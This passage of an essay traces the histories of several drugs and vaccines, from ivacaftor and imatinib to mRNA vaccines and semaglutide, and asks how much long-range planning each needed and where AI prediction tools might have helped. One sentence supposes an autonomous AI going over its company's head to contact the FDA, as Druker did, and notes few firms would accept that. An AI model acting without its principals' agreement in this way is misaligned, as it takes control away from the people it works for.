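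Aurora's scientists designed a test that used cells containing the human channel, along with a dye whose glow changed when charged particles crossed the cell's surface. Robots could then add a different compound to each well and look for a change in the glow. The team screened about 228,000 compounds, and chemists improved one of the hits into ivacaftor, checking their progress on lung cells taken from patients. The FDA approved the drug in January 2012 for a mutation that about 4% of patients carry.

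This was phenotypic screening because nobody specified how a compound had to act, although researchers knew which protein was at fault. Leaving the mechanism open was useful. Vincent, Nueda and colleagues (2022) note in *Phenotypic Drug Discovery* that such screens found both compounds like ivacaftor, which help the channel open, and an unexpected second kind, which help the protein fold properly and reach the cell's surface. A combination of ivacaftor and two drugs of the second kind was approved in 2019 and can treat about 90% of patients.

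Ivacaftor treats cystic fibrosis, which has few patients, and its development needed fourteen years of funding. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation provided much of the money but did not do the chemistry. No one had to restart the project after a well-known failure.

### Why the test matters more than the count

Ivacaftor's screen was hundreds of times larger than Tu's, but size is a poor guide to a screen's value. A simple model shows why. Suppose every candidate has a test score *S* and a true benefit in patients *B*. Measure both in standard deviations from the library's average, and assume that they are jointly normal (both follow bell curves and are related in a straight line) with correlation *r*. Then

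*B* = *rS* + *E*,

where *E* is the part of the benefit that the test can't detect. *E* averages zero whatever the score, so choosing the highest score does nothing to improve it. The expected benefit of the top scorer among *N* candidates is therefore

*r* × *m*(*N*),

where *m*(*N*) is the expected highest value in *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

*m*(*N*) grows very slowly with the size of the library. It is about 3.24 for a thousand candidates and 4.86 for a million, so testing a thousand times as many candidates raises the expected benefit by only half. A test with *r* = 0.5 and a thousand candidates gives an expected benefit of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62, while a test with *r* = 0.3 and a million candidates gives 0.3 × 4.86 = 1.46. The weaker test would need about 18 million candidates to match the 1.62.

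Small improvements in the test also raise the expected benefit substantially. With *r* = 0.3 and a thousand candidates, the expected benefit is 0.97. Raising *r* to 0.4 increases it to about 1.3, as does testing a hundred times as many candidates.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. They set one pass mark for the test and another for success in patients, rather than following only the top scorer, and calculated what share of the candidates that passed the test would also succeed in patients. Over much of the range they studied, raising the test's predictive validity (the correlation between its results and the later outcome) by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even testing several orders of magnitude more candidates achieved almost nothing. Testing more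 candidates did help when the test was already good and successful candidates were very rare.

They also looked at running several tests in a row, when one candidate in ten was good and each test had a pass mark that one in ten would reach. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each success. Three tests with correlations of 0.6 needed 70, and a smaller share of the candidates that passed were good. A second test can even make the choice worse if it mostly repeats the first and does little to predict results in patients.

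Both models are simplified. Real libraries contain many near-identical molecules, so they are effectively smaller than they look, and real benefits may not follow a bell curve. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often, though not always, got similar results. A larger problem is that nobody knows *r* in advance. To measure it properly, researchers would have to give people many candidates, including the bad ones. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development*, a review, cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over to randomised trials in people, which gives a sense of how low *r* can be.

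Between 1950 and 2010, the cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation, even as testing became far cheaper. Using their model, Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened because tests that predict well lead to cures, and researchers then move to diseases for which the tests are poor. This remains a hypothesis, since they have no measurements of how well past tests predicted. It fits ivacaftor, since they attribute a rise in approvals from about 2012 to better tests for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. *Predictive validity in drug discovery* (2022), which Scannell wrote with a larger group, argues that companies manage predictive validity badly because they seldom learn how good a test was until a project has succeeded or failed.

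Compactin is a smaller example of the same thing. Sankyo and Beecham both needed a better test animal than the rat. A larger library of compounds would not have helped either company, because both already had the molecule.

### Where the judgement sits

| | Salvarsan | Statins | Artemisinin | Ivacaftor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 606 preparations, not all tested on syphilis | 3,800 strains to the first hit; over 6,000 tests in all | About 380 extracts | About 228,000 compounds |
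| Time taken | About 4 years to the discovery, 1 more to sale | 2 years to compactin, 14 more to an approved statin | About 2 years to a working extract, 1 more to patients | 14 years to approval |
| Goal fixed beforehand? | Yes, though the disease changed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Longest pursuit by one planner | At least 5 years, by Ehrlich | About 7 years, by Endo at Sankyo | Over a decade, by the state project | 14 years, by the foundation |
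| New plans after failure | Several | Several | One main one, the change of extraction | Few |
| Possible as bounded questions? | Most of the testing, less so the choice of what to make next | The screen and the rat puzzle, but not the decisions to continue | Mostly, once someone doubted the boiling | Mostly |
| Planning for discovery | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Planning for development | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |

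Salvarsan's discovery rates high for long-term autonomous planning because Ehrlich had to build his library of compounds as he went, and changed both the chemistry and the target disease. Artemisinin's development rates medium because several institutes shared the work under a plan that changed little.

None of the discoveries rates low, although screening is often described as brute force. Running the tests took little judgement. Endo's colleagues could follow his procedure for thousands of broths without making a new decision, and software can now do some of the sorting, as it has in searches for antibiotics. Judgement was needed beforehand to decide that fungi were worth testing, that rabbits could stand in for people with syphilis, or that a glowing cell was a fair model of a sick lung. It was also needed afterwards, because in three of the four cases the winning candidate failed a test.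 Ehrlich's assistants rejected compound 606, compactin did not work in rats, and the first success with wormwood could not be repeated. A system that kept only the candidates that passed would have discarded all three.

An AI that only answers questions could have helped with much of this. "Which animals control their cholesterol the same way people do?" is a bounded question, and a good answer in 1974 might have saved Endo two years. A program that predicted benefit in patients better than existing tests would be more useful than a much larger library of compounds, and it would need no goals of its own. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often sense which tests to trust but choose faster or more fashionable ones anyway. If so, these scientists already have a rough answer but lack a reason to act on it.

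Persistence is harder to replace. Merck knew in 1980 that lovastatin lowered cholesterol and that the evidence linking it to cancer was a rumour. An adviser could have estimated the risk, but Merck had no data from Sankyo to give the adviser. Development resumed because of a few doctors whose patients had run out of other treatments.

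## Drugs designed to act on a known mechanism

Endo chose which enzyme to block before he tested any broths, but he had to hope that some fungus already made a molecule that would block it. Drug designers try to build the molecule themselves. Both approaches are target-based discovery, the search for a drug that acts on a molecule already believed to matter in the disease. Designers have more to plan because what they make next depends on how the last few compounds behaved.

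### The loop of making and testing

Designers begin with a causal hypothesis, for example that histamine makes the stomach release acid, so a drug that blocks histamine would let ulcers heal. They then need a molecule to start from, often the body's own hormone or the substance the target enzyme normally works on, since that must already fit the target. They also need a test that measures the effect they want. After that they optimise the molecule by making and testing variants, using each result to choose the next one.

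The loop can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a molecule has four places that chemists can change, with ten possible chemical groups for each. That allows 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 compounds. If the four places affect the result independently, the chemists can find the best group for one place, keep it, and move on to the next, testing about 40 compounds in total. If the places interact, they may miss the best combination, and they have to judge when to reopen an earlier choice.

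The loop does nothing to correct a wrong hypothesis about the disease, and in all three cases below many experts doubted the hypothesis.

### Cimetidine

Before he started on ulcers, the Scottish pharmacologist James Black worked at the British company ICI, where from 1958 he looked for a compound that would relieve angina by stopping adrenaline from stimulating the heart. Black (1988) recalled in *Drugs from Emasculated Hormones* that his team tested a compound called DCI, saw it stimulate a guinea pig's heart, and rejected it. They later built a more precise test, using small muscles from inside the heart, and were astonished to find that DCI blocked adrenaline there. This led them to propranolol, the first clinically useful beta blocker.

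ICI was not interested in Black's next project, according to *Sir James Whyte Black*, a profile by the British doctors' defence organisation MDDUS. In 1964 he took it to the English laboratories of Smith, Kline & French. Surgery was then the only ulcer treatment doctors recognised as effective. Histamine was known to stimulate stomach acid, but existing antihistamines did not block this effect, only some of its others, such as making muscle contract. Black concluded that histamine must act on two receptors. He was sure he could block the second, but not that this would help patients, because most stomach specialists thought another hormone, gastrin, controlled acid directly.

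A histamine molecule is a ring with a short side chain. Black was working by analogy with adrenaline, so his chemists began by changing the ring. One variant stimulated acid secretion without making muscle contract, which was good evidence for a second receptor and encouraged the team to continue. But by 1968, according to the American Chemical Society's *Tagamet* (1997), they had made about 200 compounds and none had blocked the secretion.

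Black began to wonder whether the whole strategy was wrong and they should have been changing the side chain. His colleague Michael Parsons went back to guanylhistamine, one of the first compounds they had tested, which had seemed to be a stimulant. The team had since changed the test. They now gave rats a constant infusion of histamine to keep stomach acid near its maximum, and watched for any fall. In this test guanylhistamine reduced the acid by about 5%. Like DCI at ICI, it was a partial agonist, a molecule that switches a receptor on weakly and, by occupying it, keeps the stronger hormone out.

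The chemists then lengthened the compound's side chain and removed the chain's electric charge. This gave them burimamide, which was a real blocker, but the gut absorbed it poorly. Robin Ganellin saw that the new side chain had altered the chemistry of the ring, and corrected this by inserting a sulphur atom. He also added a methyl group in the position that had made the early variant selective. The result, metiamide, was ten times as potent as burimamide. In trials that began in 1973, it healed ulcers within three weeks but also caused a dangerous shortage of white blood cells. The team had foreseen this risk and had already prepared cimetidine, a similar compound without the suspect chemical group. The company launched it as Tagamet in November 1976.

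The programme nearly ended early. Pharmafile, a trade publication, describes it as controversial inside the company, and the American Chemical Society credits William Duncan with supporting it when closure "seemed likely". Duncan had come from ICI with Black, and he became director of the research institute in 1968, according to Web of Stories' *Working on histamines at Smith, Kline & French*. By then the team had failed for four years. Black left in 1973, but Ganellin and other chemists stayed, so one team pursued the goal for twelve years.

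Much of the chemistry consisted of self-contained questions that an outside chemist could have answered, such as how the side chain affected the ring or which part of metiamide was most likely to be toxic. It is less clear that an outsider would have questioned the strategy. Black wrote of partial agonists, "I very nearly, and could quite easily, have failed to discover them".

### Captopril

Angiotensin-converting enzyme (ACE) produces a hormone that raises blood pressure. In 1967 few doctors thought this mattered much in ordinary high blood pressure. John Vane, a consultant to the American company Squibb, suggested that someone there look for a drug that would block ACE, and David Cushman, a young enzyme specialist, volunteered. The usual test for ACE activity measured how strongly the hormone made muscle contract, which was slow and imprecise. *Design of angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors*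 (Cushman and Ondetti, 1999) describes how Cushman first developed a test that used light absorption instead.

Vane also pointed them to the venom of a Brazilian pit viper, which blocked ACE. Miguel Ondetti's group at Squibb isolated the active substances, which were peptides (short chains of amino acids), and made one called teprotide in large amounts. In the early 1970s teprotide lowered patients' blood pressure, which was good evidence for the hypothesis. But it worked only by injection, and a treatment for high blood pressure had to be a pill.

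Squibb tried to fix this by testing about 2,000 structures from 1970 to 1973, without success, according to *From vipers to vasodilators*, a history by the laboratory supplier LGC Standards. Squibb then put the project aside in favour of others.

On 13 March 1974 Cushman and Ondetti discussed a new paper describing a small molecule that blocked carboxypeptidase A, a digestive enzyme they had long thought resembled ACE. Both enzymes appeared to use a zinc atom to cut peptides, but carboxypeptidase A removes one amino acid from the end of a chain, while ACE removes two. Other researchers had worked out the structure of carboxypeptidase A with X-rays, but nobody had worked out ACE's. Cushman and Ondetti guessed that one end of the small molecule bound the zinc. If so, a similar molecule shaped like the two amino acids that ACE removes should block ACE.

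The researchers built the drug around proline, the amino acid at the end of the best venom peptides. Their first compound was weak, but it acted specifically on ACE. They drew the enzyme's active site, the pocket where it cuts peptides, and marked five points where the drug should make contact. Then they made compounds that each lacked one of these contacts, and the results confirmed all five. The remaining weakness was the group that bound the enzyme's zinc. Replacing it with a group containing sulphur produced captopril, which was 1,000 times as potent. LGC Standards counts only 60 compounds in the 18 months after March 1974.

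The contrast between 2,000 compounds and 60 shows how much trial and error a good model of the target can avoid, although the earlier work had supplied the test, the evidence from patients and the choice of proline. The Lasker Foundation quotes Cushman and Ondetti as saying that the key was "the shift in focus from the inhibitor to the enzyme". After that shift, almost every step meant answering a bounded question, such as which group binds zinc most tightly or whether the gut absorbs the compound. The two men worked on the problem for about eight years, with a break when Squibb lost interest.

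### Imatinib

Chronic myeloid leukaemia (CML) is a cancer in which the bone marrow makes too many white blood cells. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford found an unusually small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces. By 1985 other groups had found that the swap joins two genes, BCR and ABL, and that the fused gene produces an overactive enzyme. In 1990 researchers put the fused gene into the bone marrow of mice, and the mice developed a similar leukaemia. These thirty years of work by other people gave drug designers an unusually clear target.

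The enzyme is a kinase, which transfers phosphate from a molecule called ATP to other proteins. Nicholas Lydon and Alex Matter, at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, began working on kinase blockers in the mid-1980s. Sceptics objected that kinases all hold ATP in a similar pocket, so a drug that blocked one would block many that healthy cells need. Lydon (2009), in *Attacking cancer at its foundation*, concedes that the objection was reasonable at the time.

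Lydon's team was interested in BCR-ABL from early on, but its screens mostly found blockers of a different kinase, and it spent much of its effort on those. The starting point for imatinib came in the early 1990s from two colleagues who were trying to block a third kinase, protein kinase C. Their compound was weak and unselective. The chemists added one chemical group that made it work better in cells and another that made it act on ABL. Adding a methyl group then stopped it from blocking protein kinase C and strengthened its effect on ABL. One more addition helped it dissolve and let the gut absorb it, and by 1992 they had imatinib.

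The chemists who developed imatinib did not understand why it was selective. Lydon writes that their model of how it bound to the enzyme was "completely wrong". They thought it attached to the active form, but a later X-ray structure showed it attached to the inactive form, whose shape varies much more from one kinase to another. They found the drug largely by comparing one compound with the next, although it is a famous example of rational design.

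Brian Druker, a cancer doctor, had met Lydon in the 1980s while making an antibody that Ciba-Geigy used in its tests. Druker says in *Perspectives on the development of imatinib and the future of cancer research* that when he moved to Oregon in 1993, his "one goal" was to find a company with a BCR-ABL blocker and get the drug to patients. He rang Lydon, who sent him compounds. Imatinib reduced the growth of leukaemia colonies from patients' cells by 92–98% and barely affected normal ones.

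The first trial began five years after that call. Ciba-Geigy started preparing for it in early 1994 with an intravenous version, but the drug came out of solution in late animal tests, and the team had to develop a pill. Dogs then showed liver and kidney problems, so the company ran more studies in rats and monkeys. Its marketing staff worried about the small number of patients, since fewer than 5,000 people a year were diagnosed with CML (Grindlinger, 2009, *Trio receives Lasker Foundation Clinical Award for breakthroughs in leukemia treatment*). Many scientists also expected the drug to fail, because cancers accumulate many genetic faults and they thought blocking the original one would no longer be enough (Sawyers, 2009, *Shifting paradigms*). Ciba-Geigy's merger with another company to form Novartis caused further delay, and Lydon left in 1997.

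Druker kept lobbying. He had already brought in Charles Sawyers, a leukaemia specialist, who went to Basel in 1995 to help make the case. In OncLive's *Hitting the Target*, Druker recalls asking whether Novartis had spoken to the FDA and being told that it wasn't ready. So he rang the FDA himself and described the data. Someone there told him that he and Novartis had more information than most companies with drugs already in trials. Novartis was annoyed that he had gone around it, but reconsidered and approved a trial.

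The trial began in June 1998. First trials often enrolled patients close to death, but Druker, Sawyers and their colleague Moshe Talpaz chose people at an earlier stage, whose cancer cells had no other known genetic fault. The lowest doses did nothing. At 300 milligrams a day or more, blood counts returned to normal in 98% of patients. Later results suggest the choice of patients mattered, because many people with advanced disease improved dramatically and then relapsed. The FDA approved imatinib in May 2001.

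### The case for one determined team

These histories are the best evidence that some breakthroughs need people to pursue one goal for years. Each team committed to its goal before it had a usable molecule, against much expert opinion, and then went through long periods when the results gave little reason to continue. A team that judged its progress by the latest batch of compounds would have abandoned the search that led to cimetidine in 1967, and Squibb did for a time abandon the work that led to captopril.

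The people who stayed also knew things that a newcomer would not have known. Black could make sense of a 5% fall in acid because he had earlier misinterpreted his results with DCI at ICI. Any chemist could read the carboxypeptidase paper, but Cushman and Ondetti had spent years thinking about how ACE might resemble that enzyme. Ganellin reused a methyl group from a compound that was useless as a drug. Much of what these teams learned from failure became useful only years later, when someone connected it with something new.

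Finally, somebody had to protect the work, which Duncan did from inside his company and Druker did mostly from outside. Without this there might have been no cimetidine in 1976 and no imatinib in 2001, even though it was not a scientific problem.

| | Cimetidine | Captopril | Imatinib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fixed beforehand? | Yes | Yes | Yes, though at first it covered kinases in general |
| Decisions that depended on earlier results | Nearly all, including the change of side chain and the reserve compound | The choice of proline and nearly everything after March 1974 | Most of the chemistry, the switch to a pill and the choice of patients |
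| Longest pursuit by one planner | 12 years, by the company's team | About 8 years, with a break | Over a decade, by the company's team; 8 years by Druker |
| New plans after failure | Several | One main one, the new approach of 1974 | Several, mostly in development |
| Possible as bounded questions? | Most of the chemistry, less so the doubt about the strategy | Nearly all, once the focus was on the enzyme | Most of the chemistry and animal work, but not the lobbying |
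| Planning for discovery | High | High | Medium |
| Planning for development | Medium | Not rated | High |

Discovery here includes everything up to the final molecule. Imatinib's discovery rates medium because the starting compound came from a neighbouring project and the chemistry then went fairly smoothly. Captopril's development has no rating because Cushman and Ondetti say little about its trials.

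Most of this evidence comes from prizewinners describing their own successes, so it mostly leaves out failed projects, such as twelve years spent blocking a receptor that turns out not to matter. These cases show that persistence was necessary for these three drugs, but not how often persistence leads to a successful drug.

### The same loop with better predictions

The teams already had people willing to pursue the goal, so an AI would not necessarily have had to supply the persistence. The teams often lacked information, and the delays show how much of it a prediction tool could have provided.

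In the first four years of work on cimetidine, the main delay was in working out what to make and how to test it. The chemists were busy in the laboratory throughout, and one of the first compounds they made was the one they needed. They missed it because their test could not detect weak blocking and because they were changing the wrong part of the molecule. The next two years, up to burimamide, were mostly laboratory work. Management threatened to end the programme, but there is no sign that the threat delayed the work for long.

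The first few years of work on captopril were spent largely on building a test and isolating venom peptides. The three years of failed compounds look more like a delay in having the right idea, because the structure of carboxypeptidase A had been available since 1967. Management then paused the work for an uncertain length of time. For imatinib, chemistry and test-building took most of the time up to 1992. Animal studies, the failed infusion, commercial doubts and the merger all delayed the first trial, but none of the participants says how much time each one added.

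Each team could probably have run the same loop much faster with a program that accurately predicted which molecules would bind to a target, which the gut would absorb and which would be toxic. Ondetti could have used it to find small molecules that fit ACE, and most of the 2,000 failures would have been unnecessary. The imatinib chemists could have used it to find variants that would block ABL but spare protein kinase C. People would still have chosen the goal, made the compounds and decided what to predict next, so the work would not have required an autonomous system.

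Faster feedback also reduces the need for persistence. If Black had found his lead in four months, Duncan would not have had to defend four years of failure. The planning horizon in these cases was long partly because each question took so long to answer.

Cimetidine is the hardest case for this argument. Nobody had isolated the histamine receptor, so a program would have had little to work from. It would also have had to predict whether a molecule activated the receptor, not just whether it fitted. One compound that Black's team made blocked the receptor well in rats but stimulated it almost fully in cats and dogs. Predictions can also mislead. The imatinib team had the wrong model of how the drug bound to its target, and succeeded because it trusted its experiments.

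A more general adviser might also have helped Black if he had shown it his 200 failed compounds and asked what assumptions they shared. It could have told him that he had hardly changed the side chain, which would have been useful and left the decision to him. But this comes close to asking what to do next, and he would have had to doubt his strategy before he thought of asking.

Druker phoned to ask a narrow question, whether the data were good enough for a first trial, and the answer helped overcome management's doubts at Novartis. A forecasting tool that Novartis trusted could have done the same, provided that someone cared enough to ask and then keep pressing. An autonomous AI could also have made the call, but Druker made it without his partner's agreement, and few companies would knowingly use a system that did that.

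## Treatments built on decades of work by separate groups

Some treatments depend on earlier work by other groups at nearly every stage. The chemists who made imatinib started from a target that other researchers had taken thirty years to find, and hardly any of those researchers had been designing a drug. A gap of several decades between the first idea and an approved product is common, and it can have causes other than long-term planning.

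Persistence means that one person sticks to a goal for years, as Druker did. In a programme, an organisation keeps paying for work towards a goal and replaces the people who leave, as the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did. In a relay, which nobody plans as a whole, separate groups each pursue a shorter goal of their own and publish their findings, which later groups use for something else.

### mRNA vaccines

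Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for one viral protein. The recipient's cells make the protein, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Before this could work, researchers had to learn to make mRNA in quantity, get it into cells, stop the body from reacting badly to it, and choose a suitable viral protein.

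*Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications*, by Nobel Committee members Karlsson Hedestam and Sandberg (2023), traces the early steps toward mRNA vaccines. In 1978 researchers got mRNA into mouse and human cells by trapping it in liposomes, tiny bubbles of fat. In 1984 Paul Krieg and Douglas Melton at Harvard reported a way to make large amounts of mRNA in a test tube, using an enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria. Philip Felgner, at the company Syntex, then made positively charged liposomes, which bind negatively charged RNA. According to UCI News' *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines* (2021), Robert Malone combined Felgner's liposomes with Krieg and Melton's method. By 1993 other researchers had used mRNA to produce an immune response to a flu protein in mice.

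Progress then slowed. Felgner's liposomes had side effects in animals, and most researchers thought mRNA was too unstable to be a medicine. They turned to DNA vaccines, which did poorly in people, and then to engineered viruses that carry genes into cells. The founding patent claims of 1989 and 1990 have since expired, according to a history from *Nature* reposted in *Who Should Get the Nobel Prize For mRNA Covid Vaccine Development?* (Low, 2021). A company that had planned the whole project in 1990 would therefore have lost much of its patent protection around the time the first product went on sale.

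Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, kept working on mRNA. From about 1990 she wanted to use it to make patients' cells produce therapeutic proteins, and she used Felgner's liposomes to deliver it to the brains of rats. The university demoted her in 1995 after she failed to win grants. In the late 1990s she began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who had recently joined the university and wanted to develop an HIV vaccine. In Progress Educational Trust's *Nobel Prize for work that led to mRNA vaccines* (2023), Weissman recalled that people at meetings told him "mRNA will never work".

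Karikó and Weissman's main discovery began when they gave mRNA to dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system to infections, and the mRNA itself activated the cells. They first saw this as an advantage for a vaccine, but later found that the activation caused inflammation and reduced the amount of protein the cells made, so they looked for the cause. RNA is a chain built from four chemical letters. When they and their colleagues tested chains made of only one letter, only the chain of U's activated the cells. They also found that natural RNA from mammals, in which many letters carry small chemical changes, caused no reaction. In 2005 they reported that mRNA containing changed U's, such as pseudouridine, no longer activated the cells, but the paper received little attention. Three years later they showed that the changed mRNA also produced more protein.

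The delivery problem had a separate history. Pieter Cullis's laboratory at the University of British Columbia developed fats that are positively charged in acid, which lets them pick up RNA. They lose the charge in the body, which makes them less toxic. Cullis's group and several companies improved the lipid nanoparticles made from these fats, mainly to carry other genetic drugs, including short RNAs that silence genes. The first of those drugs reached patients in 2018.

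The viral protein came from a third group. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and a vaccine works better if it exposes the immune system to the earlier shape. Researchers had found in the 1990s that adding proline, a stiff amino acid, could stop a flu protein from changing shape. Others applied the idea to HIV and to a common childhood lung virus. In about 2017, Barney Graham's team at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was using the method on the spike of MERS, a coronavirus related to the one that causes COVID-19, and working with Moderna on a MERS vaccine.

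By then three companies were working with mRNA, and none was founded to prepare for a coronavirus. CureVac, founded in 2000, set out to develop vaccines against infections and cancer. BioNTech, founded in 2008, aimed to make cancer vaccines for each patient and hired Karikó in 2013. Moderna began in 2010 with plans to reprogram cells and replace missing proteins.

Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Maclean's reports that Moderna had a vaccine design within two days. BioNTech, which had been working on flu vaccines with Pfizer, switched to COVID-19. Both vaccines used modified mRNA, lipid nanoparticles and a stabilised spike protein, which according to Medical Xpress (2023) came from work in Pennsylvania, in Canada and at the NIH. Governments shared the cost, and the companies overlapped trials that developers normally run one after another. The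 BioNTech-Pfizer vaccine prevented 95% of symptomatic cases and Moderna's prevented 94%, and regulators authorised both that December.

So people planned the last eleven months closely, after forty years with almost no overall planning. Most groups knew about the work they were building on, but could not have known what others would build on theirs. "You never know what's going to be useful", says Krieg, whose test-tube method they all needed, in Lifeboat Foundation's *The tangled history of mRNA vaccines*.

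### GLP-1 drugs

GLP-1 is a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. It makes the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high, and it reduces appetite. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity, imitates GLP-1 but lasts longer in the body.

*The discovery and development of GLP-1 based drugs* (Friedman, 2024) traces the drugs' history to 1906, when a Liverpool group found that an extract of intestine could lower blood sugar. Interest faded after insulin was discovered but revived in the 1960s, when three groups showed that swallowed sugar raises insulin more than injected sugar does. This suggested that the gut was signaling the pancreas. The first hormone researchers found that carried this signal did not help patients with diabetes.

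Joel Habener, at Massachusetts General Hospital, was studying glucagon, a pancreatic hormone that raises blood sugar. US rules then restricted work on mammalian genes, so he used anglerfish, which have a separate organ that makes a lot of glucagon (Lasker Foundation, 2024). In 1982 he found that the fish's glucagon gene also coded for a second, similar molecule. A year later Graeme Bell, at the company Chiron, found a version in hamsters and named it GLP-1.

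Bell's paper appeared within weeks of Svetlana Mojsov's arrival at Habener's hospital. Mojsov, a chemist who had worked out how to synthesise glucagon, knew its structure well. Other researchers tested GLP-1 as a chain of 37 amino acids and found no effect on insulin. Mojsov noticed that the chain matched glucagon much better without the first six amino acids, and suspected that the body cut them off. She made both versions and developed antibodies to detect them, and in 1986 she and Habener reported finding the short one in rat intestine. The next year, with Gordon Weir, they showed that tiny amounts of the short version made a rat pancreas release insulin, while the long version had no effect at 10,000 times the concentration.

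Two other researchers came to study the hormone by different routes, as Drucker, Habener and Holst (2017) recall in *Discovery, characterization, and clinical development of the glucagon-like peptides*. Daniel Drucker joined Habener's laboratory in 1984 to study thyroid hormones, but the thyroid group was leaving, so he was assigned to work on the glucagon gene instead. He showed that short GLP-1 acts directly on insulin-producing cells. Jens Holst, in Copenhagen, was trying to explain why some patients' blood sugar fell too low after stomach surgery. He followed up the published gene sequences, isolated short GLP-1 from pig intestine and reported its effect on insulin, also in 1987.

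By 1993 doctors had shown that an infusion of GLP-1 could bring high blood sugar down to normal in people with diabetes. But the body destroys the hormone within about two minutes, and patients could not stay on a continuous infusion indefinitely.

One solution came from the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard. John Eng, at a veterans' hospital in New York, knew that NIH scientists had found venoms that affect the pancreas. He searched the lizard's venom for molecules that begin with the same amino acid as GLP-1 and several other gut hormones, and Eng, Kleinman and colleagues (1992) reported one they called exendin-4. According to *From Lizard Venom to Ozempic*, his colleague Jean-Pierre Raufman saw that it resembled GLP-1. Exendin-4 lasted for hours in the body. The Department of Veterans Affairs declined to patent it, and Eng had to look for a company himself. According to the pest-control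 magazine PCT, he paid for a booth at a diabetes convention, where people from Amylin Pharmaceuticals noticed his work. Amylin later brought in Eli Lilly as a partner. *For Weight Loss*, a review of the drugs, dates the first approval to April 2005.

Novo Nordisk, a Danish insulin maker, had already failed with GLP-1 several times when Lotte Bjerre Knudsen took over the work in the mid-1990s. She told Mullard (2024), in an interview for *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, that the natural hormone had irritated patients' skin. A year spent strengthening the hormone's structure had extended its life from two minutes to five, and attempts at a pill had failed too. Her team's next idea was to attach a fatty acid, which would stick to albumin, a common blood protein that would carry the hormone and protect it.

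*The Discovery and Development of Liraglutide and Semaglutide* (Knudsen and Lau, 2019) describes how the team replaced the amino acids of the hormone GLP-1 one at a time to find out which it needed. They then attached fatty acids of different lengths at the positions that seemed safe to change. After making about 200 compounds, they arrived at liraglutide, which patients inject once a day. It entered development in 1997, but the first dose was too low to work well and higher doses caused nausea. The team had to repeat a phase 2 trial and learn to raise the dose gradually. European regulators approved the drug for diabetes in 2009.

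Knudsen had thought about obesity from the start. Ole Madsen, at a research institute linked to Novo, had seen rats with GLP-1-producing tumours starve themselves. In 1996 Stephen Bloom's group in London showed that injecting GLP-1 into rats' brains sharply reduced their eating. Few companies were interested. ConscienHealth (2025) reports that Lilly walked away from a patent on GLP-1 for obesity, and Knudsen met resistance inside Novo as well. Regulators were also wary because an earlier combination of weight-loss drugs had damaged some patients' heart valves. Timmerman Report's *The Tao of Drucker* (2024) argues that only large companies had the time and money for the trials regulators wanted.

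Liraglutide won US approval for obesity in 2014. Novo's chemists had meanwhile worked through about 4,000 compounds to find a weekly version, and arrived at semaglutide. They wanted a more convenient drug, and Knudsen says the extra weight loss was a surprise. *Paradigm shift in obesity treatment* describes a trial of 1,961 adults in which people on semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight in 68 weeks, against 2.4% on placebo.

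### The polio vaccine

In 1938 President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been paralysed by an illness his doctors diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. It raised money from the public through the March of Dimes, and developing a vaccine was one of its main goals. Two American vaccines had failed in 1935, and some of the children who received them had died or become paralysed.

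The foundation directed research more closely than most charities do. In the late 1940s its research director, Harry Weaver, organised four universities to find out how many types of poliovirus existed, because a vaccine would have to cover all of them. The work was dull and used thousands of monkeys. It confirmed that there were three types, and it gave Jonas Salk, a young researcher in Pittsburgh, a laboratory and a reason to study polio.

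But the programme lacked a safe way to grow the virus in bulk. In 1936 Albert Sabin and Peter Olitsky had grown it in human nerve tissue, but traces of that tissue in a vaccine could cause dangerous inflammation of the brain. They had failed to grow it in other tissues, and most researchers took this result as settled. However, the two men had used a strain that had adapted to nerve tissue after years of passing through monkeys' brains.

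John Enders, Thomas Weller and Frederick Robbins, at the Children's Hospital in Boston, solved the problem while working on another virus. In March 1948 Weller was trying to grow the chickenpox virus in human skin and muscle cells and had some tubes left over. He added poliovirus from the freezer to them, and it grew. The foundation was helping to pay for the laboratory, but nobody there had planned to work on polio that day. The researchers also used penicillin, which kept bacteria out of the cultures and had been scarce only five years earlier.

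Salk then grew the virus in monkey kidney cells, killed it with formaldehyde, and was testing the vaccine in people by 1952. The foundation paid for a 1954 trial of about 1.8 million children and ordered $9 million worth of vaccine before it knew the result. In April 1955 the trial's director announced that the vaccine was 80–90% effective against paralytic polio.

### Who held the goal?

The table answers the four questions for each treatment. Nobody planned the decades of work behind a treatment as a whole, so each planning rating describes the work by a single person or team that required the most planning.

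| | mRNA vaccines | GLP-1 drugs | Polio vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal fixed beforehand? | Not this one, until 2020 | Diabetes from the late 1980s, obesity from the mid-1990s | Yes, from 1938 |
| Longest pursuit by one planner | About 30 years, by Karikó | Over 25 years, by Novo | 17 years, by the foundation |
| New plans after failure | Several by Karikó, few in 2020 | Several | Several |
| Possible as bounded questions? | Much of the chemistry and the spike design, but not the decision to persist | Most of the chemistry, but not the decision to try obesity | Most of the work after 1949 |
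| Planning for discovery | High | High | High |
| Planning for development | Medium | High | Medium |
| Mainly an example of | A relay, with one very persistent person | A relay, then a company programme | A programme that needed luck |

The high ratings do not mean that anyone had to plan for forty or eighty years. Karikó worked for a long time to make mRNA useful as a medicine in general, but she did not need to foresee lipid nanoparticles or a pandemic. Mojsov needed about four years to find the active hormone, and Weller's experiment took weeks.

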